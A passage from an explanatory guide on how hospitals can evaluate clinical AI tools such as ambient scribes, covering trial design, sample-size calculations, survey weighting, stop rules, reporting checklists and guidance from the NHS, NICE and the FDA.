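The row on resignations matters because a hospital may justify paying for a scribe by saying that less exhausted doctors will stay longer, which would save the cost of replacing them. A fall in burnout scores after 30 days doesn't show that doctors stay longer, though it is reasonable to hope they will.

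Easing clinicians' workload and seeing more patients can also compete for the same saved time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warn that asking clinicians to see more patients could cancel the gains in wellbeing if the clinicians who feel relieved are not the ones who save time. The San Francisco physicians gave their favourable ratings at a hospital that had not asked them to see more patients. If the hospital later filled the saved time with appointments, it would need to survey them again, because they gave the earlier ratings when their job was easier.

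## How to evaluate a clinical AI tool so that its impact can be seen

Most of the hospitals that surveyed their scribe users gave the tool to volunteers first and looked for its effects afterwards. By then, nobody could tell how the same clinicians would have worked without it. A hospital can avoid this problem by deciding before launch what the tool should achieve, how to measure that, and which clinicians will wait a few months for access.

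### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Clinicians like the tool | A survey of everyone who had access, including those who stopped using it |
| Clinicians use it | Logged use over several months, as a share of the visits or messages it could have handled |
| The work is lighter | A validated workload or exhaustion scale, before and after, compared with colleagues without the tool |
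| It saves time | Logged or observed time, before and after, compared with colleagues without the tool |
| Care is safer | Serious errors counted by independent reviewers in random samples of finished records, with and without the tool |
| Patients do better | Patients' outcomes, compared with a control group large enough to reveal a worthwhile difference |
| It saves money | Extra income or lower spending, compared with a control group, minus the full cost of the tool |

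A hospital needs evidence only for the claims it makes. If it buys an AI scribe to make writing notes less tiring, it needs a workload scale and a comparison group, but not a financial analysis. If it tells its board that the scribe will pay for itself, it has to compare the scribe's cost with the money it saves or brings in.

To assess safety, reviewers should check signed notes, not drafts. If they find no serious errors, a common rule of thumb is that the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of notes checked, so 300 notes without a serious error show only that the rate is probably below 1%. The sample should also include the patients for whom a scribe is most likely to fail. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that scribes may do worse with some accents, with people who speak English as a second language and with speech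 impairments.

Claims that a tool saves money often rest on modelling rather than measured savings. An evaluation of a scribe at nine London sites of the National Health Service (NHS) led to an estimate that adopting it nationally could save up to £176 million a year. Healthcare Management's *Ambient voice technologies* attributes the figure to economic modelling based on shorter documentation and more patients seen, so the estimate depends on clinics using the saved time for more appointments. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, report on the first phase of a national evaluation of scribes and warn that this does not happen automatically. They argue that, without deliberate planning, the saved time often becomes breathing space for clinicians, which may be valuable but does not pay for the software.

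Costs are also easy to underestimate. Besides the licence, Wang and Wang list integration with other software, training, checking the output, dealing with incidents, maintenance and oversight.

### Planning a trial for a group of clinics

Suppose a group of clinics with 400 outpatient clinicians is considering an AI scribe, and 260 of them volunteer to try it. The group wants to know whether the scribe saves time and makes the work lighter.

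The evaluation begins by defining which clinicians and visits are eligible. The eligible clinicians are the 260 volunteers, so the results may not apply to the other 140. The eligible visits are all appointments in person or by video. Wang and Wang recommend setting these denominators before launch, and separately recording visits where the tool was unsuitable, out of order or not wanted. For example, if 60 patients in 1,000 visits refuse to be recorded, the scribe is down for another 40, and clinicians use it for 450, they have used it in 45% of all visits but in 50% of the 900 where they had the choice.

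The Wisconsin trial shows how much a usage rate depends on its denominator. Clinicians who had the scribe used it for a median of 71% of their notes, yet Wang and Wang report that AI drafted only 37.9% of all notes written during the study. The figures differ because clinicians joined in waves and had the scribe for only about half of the trial's clinician-weeks. Dividing 37.9% by that half gives roughly three-quarters, which is close to the 71% median.

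The group then needs a baseline. The EHR's audit log already holds note times for the previous 12 weeks, but the group still has to survey the clinicians. It should do so before anyone knows who will get the scribe, since disappointment or excitement could affect the answers.

The group then draws lots to decide which 130 volunteers get the scribe now and which 130 get it after 16 weeks. It draws separately within each specialty so that both halves contain similar numbers of, for example, cardiologists. The first four weeks are for learning to use the scribe, and the group measures outcomes over the remaining 12. If it could train only a few dozen people at a time, it could instead start them in several waves in random order, as Wisconsin did.

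Drawing lots among individuals suits a scribe, which one clinician uses alone. It suits drafted replies less well, because nurses may edit drafts for several doctors, including some in the control group. In that case the group should assign whole clinics. This takes more people, because colleagues in one clinic tend to resemble each other. The usual multiplier is:

1 + (clinicians per clinic − 1) × ICC

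The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clinics. With 13 clinicians per clinic and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.6.

### How many clinicians the trial needs

The number of clinicians required depends on how much their note times change for reasons unrelated to the tool. This can be estimated from the Hawaii study, in which Harvey and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 8.35 to 18.18 minutes for the fall in daily note time among 45 regular users. The interval extends 4.9 minutes on either side of its centre, which is 2.015 standard errors for 45 people, so the standard error is 2.44 minutes. Multiplying by the square root of 45 gives a standard deviation of about 16.4 minutes for the change in a clinician's daily note time.

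For the conventional 80% power and .05 threshold, the number of clinicians needed is:

clinicians per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation)² / (difference to detect)²

| Difference in daily note time | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|
| 13.6 minutes (the raw fall in Hawaii) | about 23 |
| 10 minutes | about 42 |
| 6 minutes | about 117 |
| 3 minutes | about 469 |

Halving the difference a trial must detect quadruples the number of clinicians it needs. The group should therefore choose the smallest saving that would change its decision, not the one it hopes for. Suppose a scribe must save at least half an hour a week, or 6 minutes a day, for the group to buy it for its time savings. The trial then needs 117 clinicians in each arm, or 130 if the group expects one in ten to leave or go on long leave.

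These numbers apply only if the group compares changes from the baseline. Clinicians' note times differ far more from one another than they change from month to month. In Hawaii, the standard deviation of daily note time during the pilot was 31 minutes, almost twice the standard deviation of the change. A trial that compared only final note times would need about 425 clinicians per arm to detect the same 6 minutes, or about 600 more in total than one that used the baseline.

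The estimated standard deviation of 16.4 minutes comes from 45 enthusiastic users at one organisation, and another group's note times may vary more. If the standard deviation were 20 minutes, the trial would need about 174 clinicians per group. The clinics can check their variation in advance by calculating how much each clinician's note times changed between two earlier periods without a scribe.

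### How partial use dilutes the effect

Planning for a saving of 13.6 minutes would be a mistake even if the scribe worked as well as it did in Hawaii, because that figure describes only the 45 of 79 clinicians who used it for at least 60% of their notes. If the other 34 saved nothing, the average saving among everyone with access would be 13.6 × 45/79, or 7.7 minutes. Detecting that takes about 70 clinicians per group, three times the 23 in the table. If only half of those with access benefit, the trial needs four times as many people.

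Some of the 13.6 minutes saved may also have had other causes. In Los Angeles, note times fell by 41 seconds among Nabla users, but they also fell in the control group, so Nabla could account for only 23 of those seconds. If the same proportion applied in Hawaii, the saving would shrink to 7.6 minutes a day among regular users and to an average of 4.3 across all 79. A trial would then need more than 220 clinicians per group.

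Solving this problem by analysing only the people who used the tool would invalidate the comparison. The next table gives invented results for the clinic group, assuming for simplicity that nobody leaves.

| Group | Clinicians | Change in daily note time |
|---|---|---|
| Given the scribe: regular users | 70 | −11 minutes |
| Given the scribe: occasional users | 40 | −3 minutes |
| Given the scribe: never started or stopped | 20 | −1 minute |
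| **Given the scribe: everyone** | **130** | **−7 minutes** |
| **Waiting for the scribe** | **130** | **−2 minutes** |

The effect of offering the scribe is the difference between the two bold rows, 5 minutes a day. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Hawaiian standard deviation, is about 1 to 9 minutes. A manager who looked only at regular users would report 11 minutes, more than twice as much. But regular users selected themselves, and nobody knows which of the waiting clinicians would have become regular users.

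The group can still estimate how much time regular users saved. If the scribe saved the other 60 clinicians no time, the 70 regular users account for the whole 5-minute average, so they saved an average of 9.3 minutes (5 ÷ (70/130)). If occasional users also saved some time, regular users saved less than that.

Everyone assigned to the scribe therefore stays in the analysis, including those who stopped using it. Their note times are still in the log, so including them requires no extra data collection. If a tool passes work to other people, such as drafts that nurses edit, the evaluators also need those people's logs.

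### Writing a survey that can be checked

The clinics should survey all 260 clinicians with the same questions before the draw and again at the end. The waiting group's answers show how much ratings change without a scribe, and the first survey also shows what clinicians expected. At Stanford, clinicians' belief that AI drafts save time was almost the same before and after they tried them.

The group should measure workload and exhaustion with published, validated scales, without rewording them. Harvey and colleagues' study in Hawaii measured burnout with a single, unvalidated five-point question, which limits what its result can show.

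Survey questions about time should have clinicians estimate minutes as well as rate their agreement. They should also define the period, so that the answers can be compared with the log: "On a typical clinic day in the past two weeks, how many minutes did you spend writing notes after 5:30 pm?" This question is about time spent rather than time saved, because the METR programmers reported fairly accurately how long each task had taken but misjudged how much AI had helped. If the group includes the same question in both surveys, it can calculate the change itself.

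Evaluators can still ask clinicians how they think the tool affects their work, provided that "slower" is as easy to choose as "faster". For example, they could ask whether a typical note takes more time, less time or about the same with an AI scribe, and how many minutes the difference is.

In their Swedish study of the Tandem scribe, Sanmark and colleagues asked clinicians for their documentation time in minutes. But they surveyed clinicians only once, so the "before" figure was recalled from memory. They mention earlier research in which clinicians overestimated their documentation time, often by as much as a factor of two, though the estimates correlated moderately with the real times.

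The Swedish survey also shows why a study should report how it selected the people it surveyed, along with the response rate. Of the 1,295 clinicians whose notes the study analysed, 517 met the survey's conditions, which included at least three months of use and more than 100 notes. The researchers invited 451 of them, and 177 answered, which is 39% of those invited but 14% of the 1,295. Among those who answered, 162 wanted to keep using the scribe. They make up 92% of respondents, but one in eight of the 1,295 clinicians who had used it.

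Weighting can correct part of this problem. In the invented clinic group, 50 of the 70 regular users answer the final survey, and 45 of them want to keep the scribe. Of the other 60 clinicians with access, 15 answer, and six want to keep it. The raw result is 51 out of 65, or 78%. But each regular user who answered represents 1.4 people, and each of the other clinicians who answered represents four. Weighting the answers accordingly gives (45 × 1.4 + 6 × 4) / 130, or 67%.

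Weighting assumes that the 15 who responded resemble the 45 who didn't, which may not be true. Sanmark and colleagues weighted for profession, type of clinic, number of notes, editing time and when each clinician started. Their results barely changed, but the weighting covered only clinicians eligible for the survey, so it could not account for those who had stopped using the scribe too early to qualify. Short phone calls to ten randomly chosen clinicians who didn't respond would be a useful check.

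Matching survey answers to logs requires names, and people may answer more kindly or cautiously when their names are attached. As a practical compromise, a health care provider in Sweden replaced the names with codes and kept the key. An analyst with no ties to the scribe's maker received only the coded data.

### Deciding in advance when to stop, expand or pay

Wang and Wang propose setting three kinds of threshold before results arrive. Otherwise, a hospital that has already trained its staff may find reasons to keep almost any tool. A stop rule, if triggered, suspends the tool whatever its benefits. A progression criterion must be met before the tool is extended to more people, but missing it need not end a safe pilot. A value target compares the tool with the existing way of working. Each threshold needs a denominator, a period, a person in charge and an agreed response if the data are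 unclear.

For the clinic group, the thresholds might look like this.

| Kind of threshold | Example | If the scribe fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rule | Serious errors in signed notes are no more common than in notes written without the scribe | Suspend it and investigate |
| Progression criterion | Clinicians use it for at least half the visits where they have the choice | Keep the pilot at its present size and find out why |
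| Value target | Daily note time falls by at least 6 minutes more than in the waiting group | Negotiate the price, offer it to fewer people or drop it |

In the invented results, clinicians used the scribe for exactly half the available visits, so it passes the progression criterion. The estimated saving of 5 minutes misses the value target of 6, but the confidence interval includes 6. If the group had agreed beforehand to extend the trial in that case, it would not need to argue about whether 5 is close enough. If the group found that exhaustion fell clearly and decided to buy the scribe for that reason, it should justify the purchase by the relief to clinicians, not by the time saved.

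Wang and Wang give three hypothetical events that could trigger a stop rule: a statement about the wrong patient in a signed discharge summary, identifiable data sent outside an approved system, and a message that reaches a patient without the required human approval. Low use would instead be a reason to change the tool or the training.

A stop rule triggered by a single serious error may be unworkable for scribes. Based on the UC Davis figures, about 0.8% of drafted notes could enter the record unedited with a serious error. The 130 clinicians with the scribe might produce 1,000 drafted notes a day, so roughly eight a day would trigger the rule. Even at a tenth of that rate, the group would have to suspend the scribe in its first week. Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so the stop rule in the table compares the two error rates. To apply it, reviewers need recordings of some visits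 in the waiting group, made with the patients' consent and only for the audit.

Wang and Wang say their scheme has not been validated. They set no universal cut-offs, explain that their examples do not mean a tool must be free of errors, and call for studies of whether the scheme leads to better decisions. The scheme draws on established frameworks for introducing new practices into health care, but no evidence yet shows that hospitals using it choose better tools.

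### What reporting guidelines ask of researchers

A hospital that relies on studies done elsewhere needs to know exactly what those studies tested. Reporting guidelines list what a published study should describe. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) discusses three of them: DECIDE-AI for the first small studies of decision support with real patients, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI for reports of trial results.

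DECIDE-AI came out of a consensus process with 151 experts. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors (how people work with the tool) and preparation for larger trials. If a pilot like the one in Portugal followed DECIDE-AI, it would report on safety and on how doctors used the answers, alongside the ratings.

CONSORT-AI is a guideline for reporting trials of AI, published in 2020, before large language models reached clinics. Researchers who follow it state which version of the AI they used, how it fitted into the setting, what skills users needed and what errors it made. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of randomised trials against it.

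| Information | Reports that gave it in full |
|---|---|
| What the AI produced | 95% |
| How the output contributed to decisions or care | 51% |
| Errors and how researchers found them | 36% |
| Version of the AI, including any changes | 23% |
| How researchers handled poor or missing input | 0% |

The scoring was strict, since a report got credit for an item only if it met every part. Even so, a hospital often can't tell from a published trial whether the product on sale is the one researchers tested. Only nine reports cited the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline. They covered 64% of the applicable items in full, compared with 47% for the rest, though more careful researchers may simply be more likely to cite a guideline.

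Ko and colleagues argue that some of the gaps come from the checklist. It was written for AI that reads standard inputs such as scans, whereas the input to a language model is whatever the user types. It also doesn't ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers), and only 27% of the reports gave it. Newer checklists called TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLAIM-GEN cover language models and generative AI, but neither is for randomised trials, so they call for a further extension. More checklists may not be enough, as *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* counted 27 AI-specific ones published between 2020 and 2025.

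A study can also satisfy a checklist and still be weak. For example, researchers could fully describe a trial whose only outcome is clinicians' answers to a question about whether the tool saves time.

### What health authorities ask for

The third version of NHS England's guidance on scribes, from July 2026, tells hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also suggests comparing reported with observed metrics, which is close to the comparison that Adler-Milstein and colleagues made in San Francisco. Pilots may last up to four months, which is long enough for a trial like the 16-week one above.

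NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers, who must provide evidence that their product has brought real benefits in the NHS setting they propose. But the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their applications are complete. The registry grew from 8 to 23 suppliers between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*.

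In England, the push to adopt ambient scribes is ahead of national guidance on evaluating them. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that national planning guidance directs organisations to deploy scribes "at pace". The same page, last edited in May 2026, lists guidance on evaluation and monitoring among the documents NHS England will publish during 2026 and 2027.

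The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, has a more general framework. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in 2022) sorts products by risk. Tier A is for tools that aim to free up staff time or reduce costs, and tier C includes tools that inform or drive decisions about patients. A scribe that only writes notes would therefore fall into tier A, and a tool like AI Consult in Nairobi into tier C.

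NICE's *Evidence standards tables* require evidence of effectiveness only for tier C products, but suppliers of products in every tier must provide real-world evidence that the claimed benefits can be achieved in practice. A supplier that claims its tool saves time should therefore be able to show that it does. However, buyers are not required to follow the framework.

*NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, reviewed 33 evaluations covering 236 digital products. Of the 27 evaluations that were complete, 23 recommended early or routine access to at least some of the products. In 15, NICE also found an essential gap in the evidence of effectiveness, because studies lacked a comparison with standard care or were too short.

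In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relaxed its oversight of software whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that frameworks for evaluating performance in real use are among the FDA's priorities for 2026 but had yet to appear. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* says the agency has asked the public how to monitor AI devices after launch, including how to combine clinical outcomes with user feedback. For now, American hospitals that buy an AI scribe have to set most of their own standards.

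### Are trials too slow?

AI products change every few months, so a trial may describe a version that no longer exists. Sanmark and colleagues make this point about scribes and add that hospitals are now deciding whether to adopt them. In THIS Institute's *New online community to guide the future of ambient voice technology*, Hugh Alderwick, policy director at the Health Foundation, a British charity, calls for new evaluation methods that can keep up with innovation. METR's trials of programmers had this problem, as the slowdown measured in early 2025 was out of date within about a year.

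Much of the delay, however, comes from publication. The Hawaii pilot ended in February 2025, and the article appeared in June 2026. A hospital that runs its own trial can read its results a few weeks after the last visit. The trial doesn't have to delay the launch either. Few hospitals can train all their clinicians in one week, so some will wait anyway, and drawing lots to decide the order of training takes almost no extra work.

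Wisconsin ran its trial of an AI scribe as part of the normal rollout. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes a live dashboard of use and documentation accuracy, and regular comparisons with clinicians who did not have the scribe. In the preparatory phase, a change to a note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis-code documentation from 79% to 35%. Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained users. A yearly satisfaction survey or a trial that measured only time would probably have missed the drop.

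Checking that many notes by hand would have been slow, so the team built a language model to do it. Its results correlated at 0.97 with those of professional coders. Highly correlated results can still differ by a constant amount, but the correlation is good enough for spotting a sudden drop.

Monitoring alone compares results before and after an update, so it can't separate the update's effect from other changes. If note times rise in the month after an update, the cause could be the update or the start of the flu season. A hospital that controls who receives updates can give each one to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves. With 130 clinicians in each half, a comparison over twelve weeks could detect a change of about 6 minutes a day. Four weeks of data are noisier, so a four-week comparison would detect only larger changes, but those are the ones that need a quick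 response.

The objection is strongest for patients' outcomes. The researchers in Nairobi estimated that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients, and few tools will stay the same long enough to recruit that many. Hospitals could reach that number faster by pooling their data, but only if they measure the same things. Shand and Morris found that most studies of scribes report similar-sounding measures, such as time in notes, but define them differently. Health Innovation West Midlands is helping to run a national programme, due to end in March 2028, that will give NHS organisations a common set of outcomes and a core dataset.
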